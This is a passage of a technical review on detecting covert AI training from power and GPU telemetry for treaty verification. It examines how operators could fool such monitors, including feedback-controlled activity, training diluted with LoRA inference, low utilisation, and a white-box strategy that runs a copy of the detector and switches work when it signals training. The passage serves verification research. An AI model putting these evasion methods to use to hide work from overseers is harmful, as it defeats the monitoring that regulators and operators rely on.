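A company that trains a model in secret keeps the finished weights on its own disks and doesn't have to send anything to anyone. It therefore needs no secret codebook, and no Bob has to decode a weak signal. But the verifier faces the same statistical problem as Willie, and the earlier formula for *n* leads to a square-root law for training time.

Suppose the operator trains in a randomly chosen fraction *f* of the windows, and training raises the score in those windows by *D* standard deviations. The average shift is then *fD*. The number of training windows that the operator can fit in before the verifier reaches 95% detection, with 0.1% false alarms, is

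$$nf = \frac{z_\alpha + z_\beta}{D}\sqrt{n}.$$

With *D* = 1 and five-minute windows, this comes to about 37 hours of training in a month, or 5.3 days in a year. Under the square-root law, a run that needs 30 days of the machines' time would take about 32 years. If the operator's disguise reduced *D* to 0.1, the same run would take 116 days. The law is therefore a strong constraint only when each training window is reasonably visible.

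*Covert Cycle Stealing in a Single FIFO Server* (Jiang, Nain and Towsley, 2020) proves similar laws for computing jobs. In its example, a data-centre administrator promises a server to one customer and secretly resells some of its time. Willie, now the customer, submits jobs at random times, and the server handles them in order of arrival. Alice occasionally slips in a job just as the server finishes Willie's work. If another of Willie's jobs arrives before hers is done, he sees an unexplained delay.

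If job lengths follow an exponential distribution and Alice's jobs are on average less than twice as long as Willie's, she can hide about √*n* jobs over *n* busy periods. Longer jobs are much harder to hide. If hers are four times as long, the number she can hide grows only with the fourth root of *n*, so over 10,000 busy periods she can hide on the order of 10 jobs, compared with 100 under the square-root law. If she keeps inserting jobs with the same probability after every busy period, Willie eventually detects her.

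*Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (Sahithi, Yardi and Ravi, 2026) studies a server whose operator adds extra jobs at a low, steady rate. The customer sees either how many jobs the server handled in each busy period or how long the period lasted. Earlier work showed how to hide about √*n* jobs from a customer who sees the counts, but only a constant number from one who sees the durations. Sahithi and colleagues prove that √*n* is the limit in both cases.

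The constant has also been derived for the job counts. If the customer's own jobs keep the server busy half the time, the operator can add about 49 jobs over 10,000 busy periods while the customer's error probabilities still add up to at least 0.9. The server handles about 20,000 legitimate jobs over those periods, so the hidden jobs make up about 0.25% of the total. Over a million busy periods, their share falls to about 0.025%.

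These results assume that the customer knows the normal pattern of work, gets honest figures, and measures something the hidden jobs affect. Jiang and colleagues did not let Willie's jobs interrupt Alice's, because otherwise she could run hers whenever the server was idle and stop as soon as he needed it. He would see no delays, however much she computed. A power meter would still register the extra electricity, so a verifier may be able to detect work that a customer can't.

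The square-root law restricts hidden training more than hidden messages if the verifier knows what normal activity looks like. A 100-bit password is worth stealing, but a few dozen extra jobs are of little use to someone training a large model.

### When the verifier does not know what is normal

The verifier has to know what average an honest workload would produce, and this is a serious weakness. A chatbot's load changes with the season, the latest product release and its users' habits. It also depends on the operator's scheduling and choice of model. If the verifier doesn't know the honest average, more data may only give it a more precise measurement that it can't interpret.

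*SNR Walls for Signal Detection* (Tandra and Sahai, 2008) shows that small errors in a radio receiver's model of the noise can create an "SNR wall". Below this signal-to-noise ratio, a detector is unreliable no matter how long it observes.

The wall is easy to derive for a detector that measures total power. Suppose the receiver knows the noise power only to within a factor ρ in either direction, so the true value lies between σ²/ρ and ρσ². A high reading could then be strong noise alone, or weak noise plus a signal. The receiver can rule out the first explanation only if the signal's power exceeds

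$$\left(\rho - \frac{1}{\rho}\right)\sigma^2.$$

With 10% uncertainty, ρ is 1.1 and the signal has to be at least 19% as strong as the noise. With 1% uncertainty, 2% is enough.

The same reasoning applies to a verifier's average score. Suppose training raises the score by an amount *s*, but the honest average could be up to *b* higher or lower than the verifier thinks. The verifier has to set its threshold for an honest operator at the top of this range and still catch a cheating one at the bottom. Only *s* − 2*b* of the shift is left to detect, and the number of windows becomes

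$$n = \left(\frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{s - 2b}\right)^2,$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the score. For the earlier example, which took 7.8 days with a perfectly known average, the observation times are as follows:

| Uncertainty about the honest average, as a share of the shift from training | Time needed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.8 days |
| ±25% | 31 days |
| ±40% | 195 days |
| ±50% or more | No length of time is enough |

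In that example the shift is a tenth of a standard deviation, so an error of one-twentieth of a standard deviation in the honest average is enough to defeat the verifier. The limit is half the shift, whatever the value of σ. Adding noise with a known, steady average only slows the verifier down, but adding activity whose average the verifier can't predict increases *b* and may stop it altogether.

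Research on covert communication supports this. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude lasting uncertainty about the noise level from their proof, and they cite studies in which such uncertainty lets Alice, the sender, transmit more covertly than the square-root law allows. In some of these studies, a jammer varies the noise at the receiver of Willie, who is trying to detect her, and under certain conditions Alice can transmit at a constant rate indefinitely. An operator hiding training can act as both Alice and the jammer, because it runs the hidden work and produces the noise around it.

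Ahmadi and colleagues also mention work in which the communicating parties can shape the default behaviour that Willie treats as innocent. Constant-rate hiding may be possible in that case, which is a concern because an operator who designs the declared workload is in a similar position. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) describes another exception, in which Alice and Bob hide messages in the timing of jobs in a queue and can sustain a constant rate if they have enough secret keys.

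*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much undeclared computation an operator could fit within a given amount of electricity. It assumes a perfect meter, because ordinary measurement noise averages out over time. Averaging does not remove uncertainty about how much energy a chip uses per operation. On an NVIDIA A100, multiplying 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mainly on the numbers involved. An operator could therefore declare work that might plausibly need a lot of energy, run it using less, and use the remaining energy for something else.

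In the worst case, a verifier using the power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is counted in 16-bit operations and the hidden work could use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. The calculation assumes that every unknown favours the cheater at once, which may not be possible in practice, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. These figures measure the amount of computation, and a verifier might still recognise what kind it was from how the power varies over time.

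The verifier's best response is to learn more about the honest workload. When Kimpson, Baker and Graham let the verifier re-run the declared work under known conditions, and added the strictest of their other restrictions, the worst case fell from 116% to 5.9%. To detect training from its rhythm, they suggest setting the threshold with recordings from periods known to be free of training, or with artificial recordings derived from each measurement. Someone has to confirm that the training-free periods contain no training, because an operator who trained during calibration would make its training look normal.

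A verifier that measures total power needs to know how busy the chatbot should be. A verifier that compares the strength of a rhythm with the rest of the same recording depends less on this, because a busier day raises both. It still needs to know how often honest workloads produce such a rhythm.

### Independent noise, targeted noise and imitation

How much a disguise helps an operator depends on how it changes the two distributions the verifier is trying to tell apart.

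Noise that is independent of the training widens both distributions but leaves the distance between their averages unchanged, so a verifier that knows the honest average can still detect the training by taking more observations. Similarly, MeMoir's channel kept working alongside games and video. To make the verifier wait 100 times as long, the operator needs ten times the original standard deviation. If the noise consists of extra work, that can leave little capacity for training.

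An operator can hide training more effectively with the same effort by targeting the feature that reveals it, as MeMoir's defence targeted the sender's frequency. The operator could disturb the regular rhythm of training so that a detector looking for one frequency no longer finds it. This reduces the shift *s* itself, possibly to a level where uncertainty about the honest average hides what remains.

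The weakness of targeted noise is that training affects several measurements. If two scores vary independently and training shifts them by *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> standard deviations, the best combination of the two has a shift of

$$d = \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2}.$$

Suppose the shifts are 0.3 for the rhythm and 0.1 for memory use. Together they let the verifier reach its standard in about 19 hours. If the operator completely removes the rhythm, the verifier can still detect the training from memory use alone after 7.8 days. A receiver can't recover a message sent at a single frequency by checking other frequencies, but a verifier can use any feature that the operator has failed to disguise, including one that the operator doesn't know about.

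An operator using imitation tries to make the measurements from hidden training follow the same distribution as those from the declared work. If the joint distribution of all the features matches, the total variation distance is zero and the verifier can only guess, however long it watches. No amount of independent noise achieves this, because the averages still differ.

If the verifier knows the honest distribution well, the operator has to imitate it very accurately. To go undetected over a year of independent five-minute windows in the earlier example, the operator would have to keep the average score within about 1.5% of a standard deviation of its honest value while the chips carry out the backward passes and updates that training requires. Imitation is much easier if the verifier is uncertain about the baseline, because the operator then only has to stay within the range that the verifier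 accepts as honest.

A disguised workload may also pass as the declared work with one detector but not with another. In the simulated power recordings of Kimpson and colleagues, the evidence against 25 of 200 runs under the most effective disguise did not grow on average, so their test would never have flagged those runs. A related test, which added up the evidence over all the ways the rhythm could have wandered, detected 36% of the windows under that disguise, compared with 28% for the original test, so the original test had missed some of the information in the recordings.

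## Noise used to protect programs from observers of power and counters

Privacy researchers have measured how well a computer's owner can stop an observer of its power use or counters from identifying which program is running. The owner corresponds to an operator hiding training, and the observer to a verifier, although these researchers want the owner to succeed.

### Steering power towards a false pattern

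*Maya* (Pothukuchi, Pothukuchi and colleagues, 2021) describes software that makes a processor's power follow a pattern unrelated to the program it is running. Fifty times a second, the software reads the power from a sensor in the processor, compares it with a changing target, and adjusts three controls: the clock speed, the share of time the processor has to sit idle, and the intensity of a "balloon" program that does useless arithmetic. Idle time and a slower clock lower the power, and the balloon raises it.

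Correcting the last error isn't enough. Suppose the target is 20 watts and the program draws 12, so the software adds 8. If the program has meanwhile risen to 17 watts, the total is 25. The total misses the target by 5 watts, exactly the amount by which the program changed, so an observer can still follow the program from the errors. Maya's controller therefore also keeps a state, a short list of numbers that summarises earlier errors:

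$$\text{State}(T+1) = A\,\text{State}(T) + B\,\text{Error}(T), \qquad \text{Action}(T) = C\,\text{State}(T) + D\,\text{Error}(T).$$

Here the error is the target minus the measured power, and the action is the new setting of the three controls. Pothukuchi and colleagues calculated the matrices *A* to *D* in advance from experiments in which they varied the controls and recorded how the power responded. This lets the controller keep the power much closer to the target.

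A constant target leaves a small jump in power whenever the program moves from one phase to another, because the controller can respond only after the power has changed. If the target were a new random level at every step, an observer could average out the randomness over many runs. Maya's target is a wave plus random noise, and the properties of both change at unpredictable moments. The observer then finds many rhythms and changes of program phase, nearly all of them false.

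### Random noise compared with shaping

To test the defence, Pothukuchi and colleagues recorded 11 benchmark programs 1,000 times each and trained a neural network to identify the program from its power use. They compared Maya with random changes to the same three controls, each time training the network on recordings made with that defence running. The overheads are relative to an undefended processor at full speed, and the last column multiplies average time by average power.

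| Defence | Programs identified (guessing gives 9%) | Running time | Average power | Energy per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 94% | +127% | −31% | about +57% |
| Controller, constant target | 62% | +124% | −11% | about +99% |
| Controller, shaped target | 14% | +47% | −29% | about +4% |

Random changes more than doubled the running time and hid almost nothing. For comparison, *Maya* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports 92% accuracy on eight programs without active disguise, even though clock speed and idle time varied between runs. The random changes failed because the programs' own phases were still visible. For example, changing the clock speed affects a program differently when it is doing arithmetic than when it is waiting for memory, and the network learned to recognise the difference.

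In two other tests, the shaped target reduced the attacker's accuracy to about the level of guessing. In the first, the attacker tried to identify which of four videos a server was encoding. Accuracy was 72% under random changes, 90% with a constant target and 24% with a shaped one, while guessing would give 25%. The constant target did worst because the videos' distinctive peaks stood out against a flat background. In the second, the attacker measured power at the wall socket to identify which of seven web pages someone was visiting. Accuracy was 51% under random changes and 10% under shaping, while guessing would give 14%.

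A defence can look much stronger than it is if the attacker's network hasn't been retrained on disguised recordings. In the 2019 tests, a network trained on recordings made without the controller scored 12% against the constant target and 13% against the shaped one, so the two defences seemed equally good. After retraining on disguised recordings, it scored 67% against the constant target and 20% against the shaped one. Similarly, testing for hidden AI training only with a detector built for undisguised workloads could make a weak disguise look as good as a strong one.

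Pothukuchi and colleagues attribute the gap between 14% and 9% in the main test to the network favouring a few answers. When they gave a network only the target patterns, which contain no information about the program, it scored 12%. But the score is an average over the 11 programs, and a network with no information should average 9% however strongly it favours some answers. The recordings may still have contained a little information, or the researchers may have separated training from test data incorrectly.

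A later test in *Defensive ML* (Nam, Pothukuchi and colleagues, 2023) showed a clearer leak. Neural networks tried to identify which of ten programs was running, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. Against Maya's shaped target, a simple neural network scored 11.4% and a convolutional network scored 22.4%. Without a defence, the convolutional network scored 91.7%. Nam and colleagues found that the controller sometimes failed to follow the target while a program was active, and that these errors could reveal how long the program ran.

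They then replaced Maya's target with one generated by a neural network, which they had trained against a classifier that kept adapting to it. This lowered the convolutional network's accuracy to 16.8%. The learned target probably did better than Maya's because it required smaller changes in power, which the controller could follow more closely. In principle, though, Maya's target should leak less because it doesn't depend on the program.

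The learned target also used less electricity than Maya's, with average power of 66 watts instead of 95. Without a defence, the average was 48 watts. In the 2021 tests, Maya had lowered average power, so its effect on power use depends heavily on the machine and on how high the target is.

An accuracy of 22.4% is poor for a spy with one recording, but a verifier may have thousands to combine. If the classifier's errors were independent and spread evenly over the other nine programs, then in 100 recordings of one program it would name the right program about 22 times and each wrong one about 9 times. At 10 seconds each, the recordings would take about 17 minutes. Against the learned target, it would take a little under an hour for the right program to lead as clearly. Nam and colleagues did not test this, and recordings from a single long run would be less independent.

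### Calibrated noise in a processor's counters

Cloud companies offer confidential virtual machines, in which the processor encrypts a tenant's memory so that the company can't read it. On some processors, the company can still read the hardware performance counters, which count events such as completed instructions and data fetched from memory. This situation closely resembles that of a tenant hiding training from a cloud company.

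In *Protecting Confidential Virtual Machines from Hardware Performance Counter Side Channels*, Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a neural network to identify which of 45 websites a tenant was visiting, with 98.57% accuracy, from four counters read a thousand times a second. Another network reconstructed the sequence of layers in neural networks the tenant was running, with 90.5% accuracy.

Their defence, Aegis, runs inside the tenant's virtual machine and executes extra instructions that change the counters. It uses differential privacy to decide how much noise to add. Suppose *x* and *x*′ are two possible true counts, and *A* is the procedure that adds noise. The procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set *Z* of possible readings,

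$$P(A(x) \in Z) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(A(x') \in Z).$$

When ε is small, any reading is almost as likely under one count as under the other, so the observer learns little from it. The two probabilities differ by at most about 11% at ε = 0.1, but one can be 2.7 times the other at ε = 1. Aegis draws its noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The noise has a typical size of Δ/ε, where Δ is the largest difference between counts that Aegis has to hide, so halving ε doubles the noise.

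This guarantee applies to each reading separately and is much weaker for a whole recording. The permitted factors multiply, so the bound for the 3,000 readings in a three-second recording is *e*<sup>3000ε</sup>, which rules out almost nothing at ε = 1. Aegis also can't remove events from a counter, so it replaces negative noise with zero. An observer who sees a reading of 100 then knows that the true count is at most 100, which the definition doesn't allow. The evidence that Aegis works therefore comes mainly from experiments.

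In those experiments, Aegis reduced the attacker's accuracy from over 90% to about 2%, which for the websites is roughly what guessing would give. Loading a website took 3.18% longer, running a neural network took 4.36% longer, and processor use rose by 7% to 8%. The same amount of ordinary random noise left the attacker with 32% accuracy, and matching Aegis's protection required more than four times as much noise. Keeping the counters at a constant level would have required about 18 times as much.

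But these low overheads apply to defending against an attacker who trained only on clean recordings. The Laplace method needed a smaller ε, and therefore more noise, against an attacker who had trained on noisy recordings. A second method, which links the noise in each reading to earlier readings, protected better against this attacker. Lou and colleagues expect defending against such an attacker to add much more overhead, but they left this out of their overhead measurements because they considered the attacker nearly impossible in practice. Pothukuchi and colleagues did train their attacker on noisy recordings. A regulator could make such recordings by running noisy workloads on its own machines.

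Lou and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could average out the noise over many recordings of the same secret. They reply that a cloud company can't force a tenant to repeat a secret activity, and that a tenant could add noise that depends on the secret and is the same each time, so averaging wouldn't remove it. The first point wouldn't help a training run, which repeats nearly the same step thousands of times anyway. Secret-dependent noise might help, because it shifts the average by an amount the verifier doesn't know.

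### Hiding a key while showing the workload

Cloud companies also use these counters to balance load between machines and detect attacks. *TEEcorrelate* (Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues, 2025) argues that Aegis makes the counters less useful for these purposes and still doesn't stop a determined host. The host can pause the virtual machine after every instruction and filter out the counts added by the noise.

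One proposal is to change the processor so that it updates the counters visible to the host only after about a million instructions, and adds a random error of at most 1,024 events. An attacker would then need an estimated 166,000 repetitions to detect a single extra event with 81% confidence. An attack that now recovers an encryption key in about seven minutes would take more than two years. Doubling the range of the error would quadruple the number of repetitions.

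The same noise would barely affect a workload monitor. If a processor completed a billion instructions in a second, the reported count would be off by about one part in a million. In a test recording, the blurred counter still showed a surge in memory activity almost immediately. Weissteiner and colleagues acknowledge that their method may give no protection when a secret changes the count by thousands. Training a large model changes the count by far more, so this kind of noise could protect a tenant's passwords while leaving large-scale training visible.

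Removing access to the counters altogether is a bigger threat to the verifier than noise. Weissteiner and colleagues note that Intel already hides these counters from the host for its confidential virtual machines, and that AMD plans to do the same. A cloud company that relied on them would lose its measurements even if the tenant added no noise.

*NVBleed* (2025) describes attacks that use counters on the links between NVIDIA GPUs, including one that identifies which 3D character a GPU is drawing. With only one reading per second, this attack still achieved an F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false identifications) of more than 40%, compared with 2% for guessing. This suggests that a verifier may not need fast sampling, although drawing a character is very different from training a model.

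### From one processor to an AI cluster

None of these studies involved disguising AI training, so applying their results to it is extrapolation. An operator controls the clock speeds and could build something like Maya for its GPUs. A tenant usually can't, so it would have to rely mainly on running extra work inside its own virtual machine, as Aegis does.

Shaping would probably slow a cluster more than a single processor. GPUs training a model together exchange results at every step, so one slow GPU can delay the rest. If each of 1,000 GPUs independently had a 1% chance of being slowed during a step, almost every step would include at least one slow GPU. The operator could avoid this by slowing all the GPUs at the same time, but the shared pattern might be easy to see in the building's total power.

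Even with Maya's measured slowdown, a 30-day run would take 44 days. Pothukuchi and colleagues suggest saving time by activating the defence only during sensitive moments, such as a login. Secret training has no such short moment, so the operator would have to keep the defence on throughout.

Maya's false pattern also doesn't have to resemble anything in particular. That is acceptable for someone hiding their web browsing, who doesn't mind if an observer notices the disguise, but an operator who has declared a chatbot needs it to go unnoticed. A verifier could use a signature check, which tests whether the measurements match recordings of the declared work. Maya's pattern would probably fail that check. The operator would need to copy a pattern from real inference and run the training without departing from it. Maya's tests don't show how much training that would allow.

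The verifier may also choose what to measure. Maya controls only the processor's total power, and its experiments cover observers who analyse that power over milliseconds or longer. Within this range, an attacker who sampled ten times as fast as the controller gained no advantage. Pothukuchi and colleagues say that defending against an observer who works at the scale of microseconds would require special hardware that responds in about 10 nanoseconds.

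Other sensors may be a harder problem for the operator. In a 2022 summary of the work, Pothukuchi and colleagues say a key challenge is hiding several sources of information at once, such as power and memory traffic. Maya's balloon program can fill a gap in the power reading by doing arithmetic, but the arithmetic doesn't reproduce a chatbot's memory use or its traffic between machines.

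## Recognising training from a GPU's own counters

Most research on identifying GPU workloads is meant to help computing centres schedule jobs well and buy suitable hardware, and does not consider users who try to hide what they are running. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released recordings of 3,430 jobs and invited other researchers to identify which of 26 neural networks each job was training. Each recording covers about a minute and contains 540 readings from each of seven GPU sensors, which measure utilisation, memory, temperature and power.

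Tang and colleagues' most accurate classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. They reduced each recording to 28 numbers describing how much each sensor varied and how each pair of sensors varied together. From these numbers, the forest identified the correct network in 93.02% of recordings from the middle of a job. Accuracy fell to 81.80% for recordings from the first minute, possibly because most jobs begin by loading data in much the same way.

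Even the higher figure may be an overestimate. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced about 18,000 recordings, and Tang and colleagues do not mention keeping each job's recordings together when they set some aside for testing. All the jobs were training runs, so the challenge doesn't test whether data from these sensors can be used to distinguish training from inference.

In *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage*, a study at Indiana University, Weakley, Michael and colleagues identified AI programs from application logs and the judgement of a panel of experts, although Rahman and Tajdari also cite the study as evidence that telemetry can separate AI from other computing. Mean GPU utilisation was 11% across 295,470 jobs that had requested GPUs. More than half of the jobs never used the GPU, and the mean for the rest was 26%, so a verifier at such a site could not treat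 a nearly idle GPU as suspicious.

Illicit cryptocurrency mining is a closer parallel to hidden training, because the person running it doesn't want the computer's owner to notice. Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, read 28 processor counters ten times a second on two laptops, which mined 11 cryptocurrencies and did 11 ordinary tasks such as video calls and games. A random forest separated mining from the other tasks with 100% accuracy on one laptop and 99.9% on the other. It did about as well on Bitcoin mining programs missing from its training data, since they all repeat the same calculation. But patterns recorded on one processor model were no use for detecting mining on another.

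Gangwal and colleagues assumed that a miner wants as much profit as possible, and so won't slow the mining down to disguise it. That is reasonable for mining, because a miner who does half the calculations earns roughly half the money, but a company secretly training a valuable model might be willing to train at half the speed to hide it.

### From nine readings to one decision

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published the first systematic test of GPU telemetry against attempts to hide training. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty depends on inspectors telling training from inference. The dataset holds 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and totals about 117 hours of GPU time. Of these, 867 were training runs (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were either an idle chip or other work, such as physics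 simulations, cryptomining and rendering.

Collecting the nine NVML readings adds almost no overhead. Rahman and Tajdari report that a more detailed NVIDIA profiling tool makes a workload take 13 to 54 times as long, which no data centre would accept for continuous monitoring.

Suppose one of the 1,000 GPUs declared as serving the chatbot is actually fine-tuning a model. In each four-second cycle, it draws 650 watts for three seconds, then 450 watts for one second while it updates the weights and fetches more data. A 30-second window contains 30 readings of each of nine signals, or 270 numbers.

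The software first converts the 270 numbers into 166 features. For each of the nine signals it calculates 13 statistics, such as the mean, the spread and several percentiles, which gives 117 features. Another 15 are autocorrelations, which compare each reading with the one *k* seconds later:

$$r_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(x_t-\mu)(x_{t+k}-\mu)\right]}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the signal. The software calculates *r<sub>k</sub>* for utilisation, power and memory at delays of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. In the example, the power's autocorrelation is 1 at 20 seconds, because that is exactly five four-second cycles, and about −0.33 at the other four delays. The remaining features include the ratio of power to utilisation, the slope of memory use, the strongest periodic component of the power signal and the share of time the chip was idle.

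A random forest then uses all the features to classify the work as AI or not. Mean power of about 600 watts and tens of gigabytes of occupied memory would make AI likely. If the work is classified as AI, a second forest classifies it as training or inference. Rahman and Tajdari left the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed out of this second forest, so it relies on the shape of the signal. Here, the power varies by about 14% of its mean and repeats every four seconds. The forest averages its trees' estimates into a probability of training, and the window triggers an alarm if that probability exceeds the verifier's threshold.

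Because the second forest leaves out the levels, an operator can't fool it just by holding the chip at a power typical of inference. The first forest lacks this protection, and if it classifies hidden training as a physics simulation, the detector never tests whether the workload is training.

One reading a second also limits which rhythms the features can capture. The shortest cycle that this sampling rate can represent correctly is two seconds, and many training steps are shorter than that. If each power reading captures a single moment, a 0.8-second step shows up as a false four-second rhythm, because each reading falls a quarter of a cycle later in the step than the one before. If each reading is an average over the whole second, most of the rhythm disappears.

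The choice of classifier mattered less than the features. A random forest of 400 trees was 98.21% accurate, a related tree-based method 98.14%, and a support vector classifier 96.19%. Logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights, reached only 89.81%. That gap suggests that the useful evidence lies in combinations of features. For example, the meaning of a rhythm could depend on how busy the chip is.

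### What the 98.2% measures

The accuracy of 98.21% combines a detection rate of 98.90% with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Rahman and Tajdari present this accuracy as a result for undisguised work, but they calculated it from 1,396 runs, and only 983 of the 1,404 runs were undisguised. Every disguised run was training, so the detection rate must include hundreds of them, while the false-alarm rate isn't affected.

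The researchers kept all the windows from one run together, so the detector was never tested on a run it had trained on. But they ran each workload about nine times on average, so other runs of the same workload could be in the training data. The 98.21% therefore reflects performance on familiar workloads, disguised or not. When they held out each undisguised workload in turn and trained a detector on the other undisguised workloads, it was 97.6% accurate on average.

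Longer windows barely improved accuracy, which was 98.15% with five-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. A window 24 times as long should have removed most errors caused by random fluctuation, so the remaining errors probably come from particular workloads that look like another type of workload for as long as they run.

New hardware was less of a problem than it was for Gangwal and colleagues. Each of the nine GPU models was tested with a detector built from the other eight. Accuracy was 100% for every model except the B200, where it was 99.8% according to the paper's table and 99.4% according to its text. Some tests within a single model had lower accuracy, such as 95.14% for the laptop chip. This is probably because the workloads on the unfamiliar GPU had usually also run on the familiar ones, so only the hardware was new.

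The detectors needed varied training data. Those trained on data from a single consumer GPU were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. Detectors trained on one data-centre GPU model and tested on another were consistently more than 90% accurate.

### Five rounds of hiding and retraining

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises, measured how well the existing detector worked against them, and rebuilt it with the disguised runs added to its training data, a process they call hardening. They tried 20 families of strategy in all.

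In the first round, the disguises changed how busy the GPU appeared. A detector built only from undisguised work caught 6% to 96% of the disguised training, depending on the strategy. In the second round, the disguises reduced memory use or imitated other work such as cryptomining, and the detector hardened in the first round caught 20% to 95%. In the third round, the disguises hid training inside inference. The detector caught only 48% to 57%, so Rahman and Tajdari added features for energy use and for how closely power and memory use moved together. In the fourth round, they combined earlier disguises and spread training over several GPUs, and the existing detector caught 71% to 100%.

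Over the first four rounds, the lowest detection rate for a newly invented strategy rose from 6% to 20%, 48% and then 71%. In the fifth round, Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader full knowledge of the detector (white-box access), and the lowest rate fell back to 6%. One strategy timed training so that it never dominated a window. Another ran a copy of the detector and switched to other work whenever the copy indicated likely training.

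After hardening, the detector caught 100% of every strategy in its training data. A harder test trains the detector on all but one family of strategies, then measures how often it catches the family left out. The average detection rate was 95.2% across the 18 families that did not use inside knowledge, and 92.2% when the two white-box families, which did, were included. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) wrongly gives the held-out average as 98.2%, which is the pooled accuracy on familiar workloads. The two are easy to confuse because Rahman and Tajdari mention the 98.2% figure in the same sentence as their held-out tests.

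Neither average is much use for predicting how a determined operator would fare, because an operator would choose the best disguise available. The averages weight all 20 families equally, including several that hardly worked even at the start. The lowest held-out rates were 59.1% without knowledge of the detector and 42.6% with it.

The held-out tests also give the evader no chance to respond to the improved detector. Rahman and Tajdari designed the early disguises to defeat the first, weakest detector, then tested them against one hardened with other disguises. A real operator who learned how the new detector worked would design a different disguise. Testing each new strategy against the preceding round's detector is closer to that situation, and detection rates in those tests were much lower.

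### Random variation, feedback and dilution

The table gives detection rates for individual families before hardening and in the held-out tests. These rates show more directly whether noise works.

| Kind of disguise | Before hardening | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupted timing | 96% | 100% |
| Random variation in activity | 91% | 100% |
| Alternating with other work | 34–36% | 100% |
| Imitating cryptomining or scientific computing | 18–27% | 99.1% |
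| Minimal memory use | 18% | 98.2% |
| Modulated utilisation | 6% | 93.9% |
| Training diluted with inference | 52–60% | 87.3% |
| Feedback-controlled activity | 0% | 80.4% |
| Low utilisation | 11% | 59.1% |
| Diluted fine-tuning, detector known | not tested | 87.4% |
| Diluted low-rank fine-tuning, detector known | not tested | 42.6% |

Random variation was among the least effective disguises. A detector with no examples of hiding in its training data still caught 91% of the training disguised this way, and a hardened detector caught all of it. This fits the earlier analysis of independent noise. The detector also uses nine signals, and randomness in the GPU's activity doesn't remove the relationships between them.

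Feedback control was far more effective at first. The program steers the chip's activity towards a target, much as Maya does with a processor's power. The unhardened detector missed all training disguised this way. It caught 80.4% after being hardened with examples of other strategies, and all of it after being hardened with examples of feedback control.

Maya was much more effective than Rahman and Tajdari's controller against an attacker who had retrained on disguised recordings. But Maya's attacker had to distinguish between 11 programs using power alone, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's detector had a simpler task and used eight other signals as well. Rahman and Tajdari also don't describe their controller's target in detail, and Maya's results show that a constant target hides much less than a shaped one. A better controller might therefore hide more than the 80.4% figure suggests.

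Low utilisation instead weakens the signs of training. The GPU's power swings are smaller, and much of the time it looks like a lightly loaded server, which the Indiana figures suggest is common. Training the detector on other disguises, but not this one, raised detection only from 11% to 59.1%. The paper's table implies that the detector had learned only from other first-round disguises, but according to the methods section it had learned from all the others. If the table is right, a detector trained on all five rounds might do better.

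Dilution mixes a small amount of training with a lot of inference. It is most effective with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. Instead of changing a large matrix of weights *W*, LoRA leaves it alone and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, and *B* and *A* are 16 numbers wide, the chip trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. At the same proportion, the model with 7 billion weights would need about 15 gigabytes of memory, compared with 14 for inference and 112 for full training (all excluding intermediate results). The optimiser update also becomes very short. This removes most of the difference in memory use between training and inference, and dilution spreads out what remains.

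Even a detection rate of 42.6% might be enough to catch training over time. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 3.06%, an hour of diluted LoRA would set off about 51 alarms in 120 windows, compared with about four on a chip that wasn't training. But Rahman and Tajdari don't report false alarms for the held-out tests, and hardening could have raised them by making the detector more likely to classify any workload as training. The 42.6% is also an average over three variants. The detector could get a similar average by nearly always catching one variant and usually missing the other two, and an operator would then pick one of those two.

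LoRA is also of limited use for building a new model, because it adapts an existing one and its small number of trainable weights restricts how much it can learn. The 42.6% figure therefore matters more for a rule against modifying permitted models than for a ban on training large models from scratch.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that dilution and idle time would be too expensive for frontier training, but they did not measure how much any disguise slowed training. A chip that trains for only a tenth of the time needs about ten times as long to finish. Gargiulo and Kulp measured training throughput losses of 28.1% to 69.3% for four strategies of their own, compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. At those rates, a 30-day run would take 42 to 98 days, which an operator might well tolerate.

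### Spreading the work over several GPUs

The detector caught at least 99.6% of training in each of the four multi-GPU families without having any examples of them. Two GPUs training the same model have to exchange results, and the waiting and communication show up in each GPU's counters. Staggering the exchanges lowered detection to 72%, but detection rose to 100% after the detector was hardened.

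None of the nine readings measures traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, although Rahman and Tajdari say their classifier learned to recognise such traffic. The two traffic readings cover PCIe, the slower link between a GPU and its host. The classifier could have detected NVLink exchanges only indirectly, for example through dips in power or utilisation while the GPUs waited for one another.

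The comparison with single GPUs is also biased in the detector's favour. Several multi-GPU strategies extended single-GPU ones already in its training data, and Rahman and Tajdari report no white-box strategy designed for several GPUs. The 99.6% result is still encouraging for a verifier, because any large training run needs many chips, but it doesn't show that an operator who knows how the detector works would do equally badly.

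### The energy argument

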